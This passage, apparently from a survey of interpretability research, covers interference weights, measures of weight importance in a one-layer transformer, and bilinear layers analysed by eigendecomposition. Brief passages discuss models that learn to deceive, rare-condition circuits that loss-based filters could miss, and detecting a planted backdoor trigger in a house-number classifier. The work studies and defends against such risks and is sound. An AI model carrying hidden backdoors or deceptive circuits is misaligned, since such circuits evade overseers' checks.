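If the intended connection is 0.9 and the network has 0.6, the interference is −0.3. Most real weights therefore contain some interference too. The ideal weights are known in the toy networks. To find them for a language model, researchers would have to build a huge network in which every virtual weight could change independently, and then continue training it. Besides requiring a lot of computation, this training might alter the features or add connections that the original network was not approximating. The team also came to doubt that a small network's weights are always a simple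 sum of a larger network's weights, since one weight can sometimes serve several connections.

Under the second definition, which uses ΔL, a weight is interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. In the triangle, each feature is again 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise. Removing the weight from A to its own copy raises the average squared error by about 0.049, because the network can then no longer reproduce A. Removing the −0.5 weight from A to the copy of B lowers the error by about 0.0007, entirely on inputs where A and B are both active.

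The two definitions agree here, but they can disagree. Suppose that A and C are always active together and that the copy of B receives +0.5 from A and −0.5 from C. Ideally both weights would be zero, so they are interference under the first definition. Because they cancel, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one increases the error, so both are real under the second definition.

Correlated features raise a related problem. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes cases in which the overlap between two features reflects how much they vary together. Activity in one feature is then evidence for the other, so the interference improves the reconstruction. The resulting weight links a feature to something other than its own copy, but it is useful to the network, so it counts as real under the second definition.

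The 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, uses the second definition, which classifies individual weights and does not require an ideal network for comparison. Applying this definition still takes a lot of computation, because each virtual weight needs its own removal test on a large sample of data.

### Testing cheaper measures

Olah and colleagues therefore tried four measures that need less computation: the size of the weight, how often its two features are active together, and ERA and TWERA, the two co-activation corrections from the work on Haiku. They counted a weight as real if its ΔL was above 0.0001, then checked how well each measure picked out the real weights.

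The team first scored the measures by precision, the share of selected weights that are real, and recall, the share of real weights that are selected. But recall counts every real weight equally, and missing an important one is much worse than missing a minor one, so the team preferred to add up the ΔL of the selected weights. By that standard, they found the measures that take little compute much more promising.

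The four measures did less well in a later test by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026). In *Matryoshka Attribution*, they rebuilt the network with 128 features and 16 dimensions. The main difference was that they fixed the compressing matrix and trained only the matrix that reads the features back out, because this reproduced the original patterns most reliably. They report that their learned method and a gradient-based one "vastly outperform" the four measures.

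Their method, also called Matryoshka Attribution, gives every weight a score. At each training step it picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring weights, suppresses the others, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This way it learns which weights work well together. Arora and colleagues object that ΔL removes one weight at a time and so misses joint effects, such as that of the two cancelling weights above. When they kept only the highest-scoring weights, the loss fell below that of the complete network, which suggests that the method had removed harmful weights.

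This comparison probably underrates ERA and TWERA. Both rely on unrelated features rarely being active together, as with oil refinement and the names of games. In the toy network, every input feature is active on 30% of inputs, independently of the others, so unrelated features are often active together. For a given output, the ERA correction therefore multiplies all the unrelated weights by about the same number, which barely changes their order. Language has much more structure for these measures to use. The learned method also needs a trainable score for every virtual weight, so it has the same problem of scale as ΔL.

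### Can alignment researchers ignore interference?

Even with a reliable filter, researchers would have to decide whether to discard what it removes. Olah and colleagues lean towards discarding it, and suggest that the answer may determine whether global analysis is possible at all. One argument for their view is that a model that had learned to deceive people would presumably do so with weights that training had favoured.

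Adversarial examples are the main reason for doubt, and the rank argument shows why interference might cause them. Suppose someone makes a small change of total length ε to the copying network's inputs, spread over the features in whatever way does the most damage. Before the bias and the ReLU, a copy's value can change by up to ε times the length of its row in the table of virtual weights. Without interference, that length is 1. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the average squared length is at least 100/20 = 5, so a typical row has a length of about 2.2. The same change can then have more than twice the effect, mostly through features unrelated to the target.

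Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial inputs in networks of this size. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack, except at the point where features settled into opposite pairs. Training on a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs reduced superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference on average as the resulting robust ones. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the robust versions more accurately, an indirect sign of less superposition.

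Elimadi's experiments suggest that robust networks achieve this by dropping features. In one experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the weak ones at every level of sparsity tested. With only 30 features left, the minimum total of squared interference falls from 400 to 15 by the formula above.

Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between feature directions to calculate the most effective attack on small classifiers. The average cosine similarity between this attack and those found by a standard search method was between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the size of the network. As the arrangements of features in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

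A safety claim about all inputs would have to account for interference weights, at least by bounding how much they could change the result, even though nothing here shows that they implement plans of their own.

Even without an attacker, the second definition can miss connections that matter only in rare situations, because ΔL is an average over a sample of data and their values are therefore small. Suppose a circuit is active on one input in 100,000 and reduces the squared error by 1 when it is. Its ΔL is 0.00001, a tenth of the threshold that Olah and colleagues used, so a filter with that threshold would discard it as interference. The filter could also discard the connections that make a model behave differently under some rare condition. A lower threshold would help only if the sample contained enough of these rare inputs to measure such a small effect.

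## A one-layer language model: measuring what each weight does

Olah and colleagues knew the intended circuit in their toy networks because they had chosen it. Nobody knows the correct circuit for a trained language model, but researchers can still remove a weight and check whether the predictions get worse. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, with a transformer small enough to write out all of its virtual weights.

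### Six families of weights

The model has 2.9 million parameters and a single layer, with four attention heads followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The team trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out biases and the usual rescaling of the residual stream, so each virtual weight is an exact product of matrices.

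A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP. The other units are the input tokens, the output tokens and the 1,024 positions in the text, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the stream. A correction term adds back whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, so the expanded model makes the same predictions as the original.

Tokens and positions together make 5,120 possible inputs. The connections fall into six families, where "tokens" includes the positions, and OV and QK refer to what an attention head carries and where it attends:

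| Family | What one weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | Direct effect of the current token or position on an output score | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → features | Direct effect of the current token or position on a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features → logits | Effect of a feature on an output score | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | Effect of an attended token or position on an output score, through one head | 83.9 million |
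| Tokens → OV → features | Effect of an attended token or position on a feature, through one head | 83.9 million |
| QK | Effect of a pair of tokens or positions on one head's attention score | 104.9 million |

The total is 331,350,016, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model. Every pair of units now has its own entry, but the original 2.9 million parameters still determine all the entries.

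One prediction shows why such a table is hard to read. The training data includes some academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the score of "E": one directly from the current input, one through attention and one through the MLP. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

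The largest weight from the token "IN" itself to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The size of this weight does not show that it is useless.

### Effectiveness

Turner, Wu and Batson measure two properties of a weight. The first, effectiveness, is how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. They express this change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They report it in nats, the same unit as the model's loss.

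Recomputing the output without each of 331 million weights would take too long, so they use an approximation based on Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a distribution is to small changes:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each output score at a given token of text, p is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and E is the average over the text. Varₚ(a) is the variance of those amounts, with each output token counted in proportion to its probability. If a weight added the same amount to every score, the variance would be zero, as it should be, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities.

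A weight w that leads straight to one output token changes only that token's score, by s × w, where s is the strength of the source. If p now stands for the probability of that one token, the variance is s²w²p(1 − p). Since w is the same everywhere, it moves outside the average:

effectiveness = ½w² E[s²p(1 − p)]

Some invented numbers show how much the probability matters. Let s be 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.000001 has an effectiveness of about 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02. The second weight is a quarter of the size of the first but ten thousand times as effective. (Its exact KL divergence is 0.018, so the approximation is close.)

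The average in the last formula does not involve w, so the team could collect the averages for all these weights in one pass over the text. They used about 537 million tokens for the whole table. ERA and TWERA, the co-activation corrections from the work on Haiku, estimate something similar but assume that a large effect inside the model also reaches the output. Turner, Wu and Batson consider their measure a small improvement, since the results are quite similar.

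### Helpfulness

An effective weight can make the predictions better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, which is the ΔL of the toy networks. For a weight to a single output token, removal changes the loss at one position by:

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

The final term, sw, applies only if that output token comes next. For the same weight of 0.5, with s = 1 and p = 0.2, the logarithm is about −0.082. If the token does not come next, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.082, so the weight was making the prediction worse. If the token does come next, sw adds 0.5, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.418.

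Whether the weight is helpful overall depends on how often each case occurs. If the token comes next 20% of the time, the average is +0.018 and the weight is helpful. If it comes next 10% of the time, the average is −0.032 and the weight is harmful. The effectiveness is 0.02 in both cases, because it depends on the probability the model gives the token and not on what the text contains.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding the sign of a weight's average effect takes a lot of text. With the formula, this takes fairly little computation for the three families that lead to the logits, but much more for the other three. The team therefore measured helpfulness only for the weights in their worked examples and for random samples of the rest, using a billion tokens for the samples.

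### Where large weights mislead

Since "utions" never follows "IN", the final term of the formula never applies to the weight between them. Removing this positive weight can only lower the loss, so it is harmful. It does little harm, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the team sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other plausible continuations in capitals.

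Turner, Wu and Batson believe this is the first time anyone has used the training loss to demonstrate an interference weight in a trained transformer. The example is convincing partly because both ends of the connection are tokens rather than learned features, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the interference.

The weights from "IN" also show why a weight's size is a poor guide to its effectiveness. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the highest. Most of the weights are fairly large but do almost nothing. But the effectiveness values have no gap that would separate real connections from noise.

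Ranking weights by size does work for some features. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its largest negative weights lead to tokens such as "European" and "fran". These connections make sense, the strongest positive ones are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

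Sorting by effectiveness helps only partly with a third feature, which responds to word endings in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. These weights are ineffective and harmful, and sorting moves them down the list. However, other harmful weights are effective and remain mixed with helpful ones, so a threshold on effectiveness would keep both kinds.

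### A feature controlled by inhibition

The fourth example is a feature that responds strongly to line breaks and only weakly to some other whitespace. Its 50 strongest activations occur in blocks of repeated declarations in computer code. Its incoming weights suggest almost the opposite behaviour. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, the weight from the line-break token is weakly positive, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens.

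The position weights are misleading on their own, because position also reaches the feature through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel. Across 271 sample texts, when one contribution rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99 on average. Their sum is roughly constant and is at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

Most of the remaining input comes from earlier tokens through attention. Line breaks and other whitespace attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them, so the direct weights determine which of them activate the feature. Suppose the feature activates only if its input reaches 1, and attention supplies 1.5 in both cases. A line break adds almost nothing, so the feature is active. A tab with a weight of −1 lowers the total to 0.5, so the feature stays off.

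ERA and TWERA would give the tab's weight a value of zero here, because the feature is never active when the tab is the current token. For weights into features, Turner, Wu and Batson instead recalculate the feature's activation without the weight. Removing the −1 brings the total back to 1.5 and turns the feature on, so the weight counts as effective. In the real model, the weights from whitespace were among the most effective and most helpful for this feature. The measure therefore recovers some inhibitory connections that the earlier corrections miss, and in this case those connections explain the feature better than the large positive weights do.

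### Removing the ineffective weights

To see whether these examples were typical, the team measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights spread across all levels of effectiveness. Ineffective weights had a helpfulness near zero, and moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This fits the way training works, since gradient descent tends to correct a harmful weight more strongly when that weight has more effect on the output.

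The team next removed weights from the whole table, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats. Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32, so training reduced the loss by about 4.9 nats. A rise of 0.07 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 7% less probability, on geometric average. Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every density.

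Most of the table is therefore unimportant to the model's ordinary predictions, and a measure that takes little compute can find the unimportant part. But the 50 million weights left after the last cut are about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the team cut the table to 1%, roughly the original model's parameter count, the predictions became much worse.

### How many weights are helpful?

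Turner, Wu and Batson estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights to see whether measuring usefulness directly would leave a much shorter list than effectiveness did. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of the weights, and 12.7% had no effect at all. A smaller share, still in the tens of percent, was helpful with statistical confidence, which means tens of millions of weights in the whole table.

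The figure of 47.6% probably overstates how much the model has learned. Suppose that, in contrast to the "utions" weight, the weight from "IN" to some other token that never follows it is negative. By the formula above, removing this weight would always raise the loss slightly, so it counts as helpful even if its sign is an accident. If many weights had accidental signs, we would expect about half of them to count as helpful. A statistically significant effect can also be far too small to matter, because a billion tokens is enough data to detect tiny effects.

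It is more useful to measure how the total benefit is divided among the weights. The team added up the positive values in the sample and counted how many of the most helpful weights it takes to reach a given share of that sum. By this estimate, 2.43% of all weights account for 90% of the total, and 13.6% account for 99%.

The first figure is encouraging because about 8 million weights, less than three times the number of parameters in the original model, would provide most of the benefit. If each weight linked two features that a person could name, and the links made sense, this would be an improvement over the original matrices. Turner, Wu and Batson find this possibility intriguing.

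Keeping 99% of the benefit requires about 45 million weights, which is much less encouraging. The last few percent of the benefit could come from rules that apply rarely but matter when they do, so discarding them may not be safe. Even 8 million weights would be far too many for a person to read one by one, and this model has only one layer.

### Is the filter at fault, or the basis?

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the main problem is the basis, the set of units they drew connections between. They suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would do much better, because helpfulness, the most direct measure of a single weight's value, also leaves tens of percent of the table, about as much as effectiveness does.

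The paper's own sample suggests that a better filter might be able to remove more weights than this. Scaled up to the whole table, the positive values add up to about 6.1 nats and the negative ones to about 0.48. The difference is fairly close to the 4.9 nats that training gained, so adding up the effects of single removals seems crude but not absurd. By the same addition, keeping only the most helpful 2.43% of weights would lose about 0.61 nats of benefit and remove 0.48 nats of harm, for a net rise in loss of a little over 0.1 nats. This would leave about a sixth as many weights as the cut that raised the loss by 0.07 nats. The estimate is fragile, because about 190 weights in the sample account for 90% of the benefit, and removing millions of weights together could have quite different effects from removing them one at a time.

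Scoring the weights jointly, as Arora and colleagues did for a toy network in *Matryoshka Attribution*, would account for such joint effects. Olah and colleagues had also suggested learning a mask (a set of switches for the weights) with a small penalty for each weight kept. A mask for this transformer would need 331 million trainable scores, which is a lot for such a small model. But people routinely train networks with far more parameters, so someone could test the idea here.

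The line-break feature shows why a joint method might help. It receives 1,024 direct weights from positions and another 4,096 through the four attention heads. Removing any one of these weights could disturb the balance between the two routes and make that weight look important, although together they supply little more than a constant that one bias could perhaps supply instead. The model had no biases, so it may have had to build constants out of other parts.

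This example also supports the team's conclusion, because adding a bias changes the units rather than just selecting among existing weights. Rules that apply to whole groups of tokens support it too. If 400 tokens in capitals each raise the scores of the same 400 tokens, writing the rule from token to token takes 160,000 weights. All of them are helpful, so any filter that removes some weakens the rule. With an extra unit for "text in capitals", the rule takes only 800 weights, 400 into the unit and 400 out of it. Turner, Wu and Batson suggest that units for languages and parts of speech might simplify the table in the same way.

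Some repetition of this kind is certain, because only 2.9 million parameters generate all 331 million weights in the table. Even the favourable estimate of 8 million helpful weights exceeds the number of parameters, so the helpful weights cannot all have been learned separately. A better filter might shorten the list considerably, but it could not combine thousands of related weights into a single rule.

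Improving the transcoder would not be enough either, though the team acknowledges that several of its features have more than one meaning. Three of the six families (tokens to logits directly, tokens to logits through attention, and QK) involve no transcoder features, so a new transcoder would not change their weights, which make up 63% of the virtual weights. The units in these families are tokens and positions, which are easy to understand, so units with clear meanings do not guarantee a small number of connections. Each of the four attention heads probably also does several things, and separating those might help more.

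Nobody has yet found a basis in which the one-layer model is sparse, so the evidence against the current basis is the failure of the filters and the repetition in the table. Choosing a basis because it gives a short list of connections is also risky. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that circuits in a learned basis may reflect both the model's own mechanisms and the abstractions that researchers chose.

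### Larger models

A one-layer model is the easiest case for these measurements because each transcoder feature acts on the output scores through fixed weights, so the team could follow a change in a feature directly to the output. In a deeper model, the change would pass through later attention layers and features first, and its effect would depend on which of them are active. Even with one layer, the team had to simplify the calculation for the QK weights, for example by treating repeated uses of the same weight in a text as independent.

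The number of weights is a further obstacle. The 30 million features of the largest CLT for Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs, not counting connections through attention. Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. Testing helpfulness for every pair is infeasible at this scale. Researchers would have to rely mostly on measures that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA, and check a small sample of weights by removing them directly. Olah and colleagues think this check should be feasible even in large models.

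Such a check would show whether a measure that takes little compute finds the weights that matter to the loss, but not whether a person can understand those weights. Turner, Wu and Batson published the filtered connections of 18 further features alongside their worked examples, to give what they call a loose sense of how well filtering works. They did not measure how many of the weights left after filtering make sense to a reader.

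## Bilinear layers: finding structure by eigendecomposition

Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the one-layer model's table is dense because of a poorly chosen basis. If so, a better basis might make it short. Linear algebra has standard ways to search for one, but they need a table that captures a layer's whole computation, which an ordinary MLP doesn't have. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the ordinary MLP with a bilinear one.

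### What an ordinary MLP's weights leave out

In a layer of ReLU neurons, the weights alone don't show how inputs combine, because the effect of one input depends on which neurons are active, as it did for the SAE features in GPT-2. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes such a layer as dividing the input space into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function. A smooth nonlinearity has no sharp regions, but expanding it into a sum of products generally gives terms for pairs of inputs, triples, and ever larger groups.

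A bilinear layer only has terms for pairs. It takes two linear readings of the input x, multiplies them entry by entry (written ⊙), and mixes the products into outputs:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

W, V and P are weight matrices. The gated layers in most current language models differ only in passing one of the two readings through a nonlinearity first. Without that step, one can multiply everything out:

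yₐ = Σ Bₐᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, where Bₐᵢⱼ = Σₕ Pₐₕ Wₕᵢ Vₕⱼ

The first sum runs over all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*, and the second over all neurons *h*. Bₐᵢⱼ is the weight from the pair (*i*, *j*) to output *a*. These weights do not depend on the input values, and the three-way table of them describes the layer exactly. Adding a constant input of 1 lets the table include biases and the effects of single inputs.

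The table has many more entries than the layer has weights. In the smallest language model that Pearce and colleagues studied, each MLP has 3.1 million weights, and its table has 67 million distinct entries.

### From a dense table to a few directions

The method starts with an output direction u, such as the direction that raises the score of one class. Multiplying each of the table's slices by the matching entry of u and adding the results gives a matrix Q with one entry for each pair of inputs. The entries for (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *i*) multiply the same product, so replacing both with their average makes Q symmetric without changing the output.

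An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q stretches, shrinks or flips without turning it, and its eigenvalue λ gives the factor. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on. With these as the basis, all the products of different inputs disappear:

output along u = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

For example, take a layer with two inputs and this matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
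|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.9 | 1 |

The output is x₁² + 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂². Every entry matters. Deleting the two entries of 0.9 would lower the output for the input (1, 1) from 3.8 to 2. But the eigenvalues are 1.9, for the direction (1, 1), and 0.1, for the direction (1, −1), so the same output is also:

0.95(x₁ + x₂)² + 0.05(x₁ − x₂)²

The first term alone gives exactly 3.8 for (1, 1), and 0.95 instead of 1 for (1, 0), so this layer approximately squares the sum of its inputs. With 100 inputs and a matrix of 10,000 equal entries, a single eigenvector would still be enough to describe the layer. A dense table can therefore be simple in another basis, which is also why Voss and colleagues could summarise some of InceptionV1's weights with a few factors.

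The discarded eigenvalues also limit the error on any input x, which is at most the largest of their absolute values times the squared length of x. In the example, the limit for (1, −1) is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is also the actual error of the one-term version. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds of this kind could support safety guarantees.

Changing the basis can also make the weights harder to read. A layer that computes the product ab has a single interaction, between a and b. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and the eigendecomposition rewrites the product as ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², which has two terms that each mix both inputs.

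### Digits, clothes and attacks

Pearce and colleagues first trained image classifiers with a single bilinear layer on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used each class's score as the output direction and drew the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but mostly respond to strokes that would make the image a different digit. On Fashion-MNIST, the main eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

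Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks were also similar, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But when the training images had no added noise, the eigenvectors focused on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting.

In one experiment with a known answer, the network had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was a picture of that 1. A single squared term suits this task because it gives the same value for a pattern and its negative. Other researchers had already worked out the task from a conventional network, but they needed the dataset and a hint.

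The team also built adversarial patterns from the weights, without running the network. Eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so adding an eigenvector for 3 to an image could also activate eigenvectors for other digits. To avoid this, the team calculated a pattern that matches one chosen eigenvector and is perpendicular to the other leading ones. Adding it to the test images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and pushed the answers towards the chosen digit. For a network trained without noise, a pattern confined to the edge of the image was enough. It used pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, so ordinary test images would rarely expose this weakness.

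### The sentiment-negation circuit

A language model has no short list of classes to use as output directions, so Pearce and colleagues used SAE features instead. They trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. Rewriting the three-way table in terms of these features gives the weight from each pair of input features to each output feature. With 2,048 input features and 2,048 output features, one layer has about 4.3 billion such weights.

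They describe one circuit in detail and say that they cherry-picked it. The "not-good" output feature in layer 4 is active on words like "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions pair a feature for negation with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output feature needs both, like a logical AND. A second output feature does the reverse and points in almost exactly the opposite direction.

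The matrix for "not-good" has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, the same pattern as the product ab above. A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. Adding a negation feature makes the positive term larger than the negative one. Together, the two eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and at 0.76 when the activation was large.

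The list of pairs is easier to understand here than the eigenvectors, which mix negation with sentiment. The eigenvectors are more compact, summarizing about two million possible pairs in two directions. But a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in the activation, so the circuit as described is far from complete.

### How well do a few eigenvectors fit?

To see how typical this circuit was, the team approximated many SAE features with a few eigenvectors each in three models: the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. On tokens where the feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave correlations above 0.75 for most features. The fit was generally worse on other tokens, so a few eigenvectors are better at predicting how strongly a feature responds than whether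 it responds at all.

The fit also depends heavily on the SAE. In the largest model, the team trained a wider SAE for five different lengths of time and approximated its features with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time of the SAE | Average correlation | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

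Only the choice of output directions changed, not the language model's weights. The error barely differs between an SAE whose features have simple weights and one whose features don't. Better-trained features turned out simpler, which is encouraging, but even the last average is well below the headline figures.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that low rank doesn't guarantee meaningful eigenvectors. They also expect problems when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular. For example, suppose an output adds up the squares of the readings along the three features A, B and C, which are at 120 degrees to one another. Q then has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. The output depends only on the length of the input, so nobody could recover the three features from it. Recovering them would require comparing several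 outputs, and Pearce and colleagues suggest applying a sparse dictionary method to the whole table instead.

A bilinear transcoder might learn units better suited to such a table. The closest published method seems to be the bilinear autoencoder in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). Each of its features is the product of two linear readings of the input, and it reconstructs products of inputs rather than the inputs themselves. According to that paper, low-rank constraints are often too restrictive because neural representations usually spread over all dimensions. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), one feature can combine several such products. Like SAEs, though, these autoencoders cannot replace an MLP.

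### Several layers at once

The 2024 experiments decomposed one layer at a time. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked three bilinear layers, each 256 dimensions wide, to classify photographs of house numbers. A standard decomposition of each layer separately gave effective sizes between 83 and 229 dimensions, so none of the layers was simple on its own.

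A layer may write to many directions that later layers don't use, so the team measured each direction's importance by its effect on the final output. They first rewrote the network from the bottom up, without changing what it computes, so that each layer preserves lengths and any stretching moves up to the next. They then worked down from the output, calculated how much each direction contributes to it, and used the eigenvectors of that measure as the new basis. The effective sizes fell to between 2.1 and 13.3. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

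So the right basis for one layer can depend on the layers above it. But much of this network's simplicity came from making little use of products between its inputs. In the first two layers, interactions with the constant input, which are linear, made up about 90% of the weights' overall size. A language model may use products more and so be less simple. The method also has to store a three-way table for every layer, and at a width of 4,096 each table would contain about 69 billion numbers.

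### Attention without softmax

Attention scores in a transformer normally pass through a nonlinear function called softmax. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) replaces softmax attention with a version that multiplies two linear attention patterns. Apart from normalisation, the whole transformer is then a polynomial, and its weights determine both where it attends and what information it moves. The virtual weights in Haiku left out where the model attends.

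Written out in full, such a polynomial would have far too many terms to read. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead use the layered structure to calculate how similar two networks are, averaged over random inputs, without running either one. They tested this on a house-number classifier with one bilinear layer by adding a backdoor: the network learned to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. The attack worked on 96% of images, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how sharply each kind of comparison separated the versions of the network saved before and after the change:

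| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| The polynomials | 0.24 |
| The polynomials, for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Looking at the outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. The polynomials showed a change and its link to the digit 9 without any images. This is relevant to the worry that a filter based on average loss would discard connections that matter only in rare conditions. But the method needs a clean version for comparison, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they detect changes more convincingly than they trace them to particular components. They also followed the training of a two-layer language transformer and saw clearer stages than with other measures, but did not extract circuits from it.

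### The cost of a different architecture

This analysis requires a bilinear model, but gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default in deployed language models, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). Dropping the nonlinearity seems to hurt performance only slightly, at least in small models. When Pearce and colleagues compared models trained on TinyStories, the bilinear model ended with a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated layer, after the same amount of data. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training. With equal computing time, the difference nearly vanished. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinearity during further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained without the change.

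Replacing softmax is a bigger change. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters and found that the version with both changes needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. He estimates that the real difference is anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, because the new attention had more parameters and the training settings favoured softmax. In smaller models, the new versions did much worse. Dooms and colleagues also found that bilinear house-number classifiers with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks. Nobody has shown how much performance would suffer in a model the size of today's leading ones.

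Another option is to keep the ordinary network and approximate it. *TensorLens* (2026) writes a whole transformer as one large table, but the table changes with the input, so it has the same limitation as an attribution graph. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived the quadratic function that best fits an ordinary MLP, assuming that its inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variation in the outputs, and its eigenvectors could be drawn as before. They also used a linear fit to attack the original network, whose accuracy fell below 50% when they removed four of the fit's main directions from the images. But the quality of a fit depends on the assumption about the inputs, and the few percent of variation left unexplained could include behaviour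 that an exact table would capture.

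## Training the features so that few of them connect

Pearce and colleagues changed the model's architecture so that they could decompose its weights. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train its features differently. Training an SAE or transcoder usually limits how many features are active but not how many connections they have, so one feature can depend slightly on thousands of earlier ones.

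*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares a feature with many connections to a Python function with 32,000 arguments, which nobody could reason about even if every argument had a clear meaning. Ignoring the weak connections isn't safe either, because they can have a large total effect, as Drori (2025, posting as jacobcd52) points out in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*. For example, 1,000 connections that contribute 0.005 each add up to 5, more than a single strong connection that contributes 2. Both projects therefore penalize connections when training the features.

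### Two SAEs around one MLP

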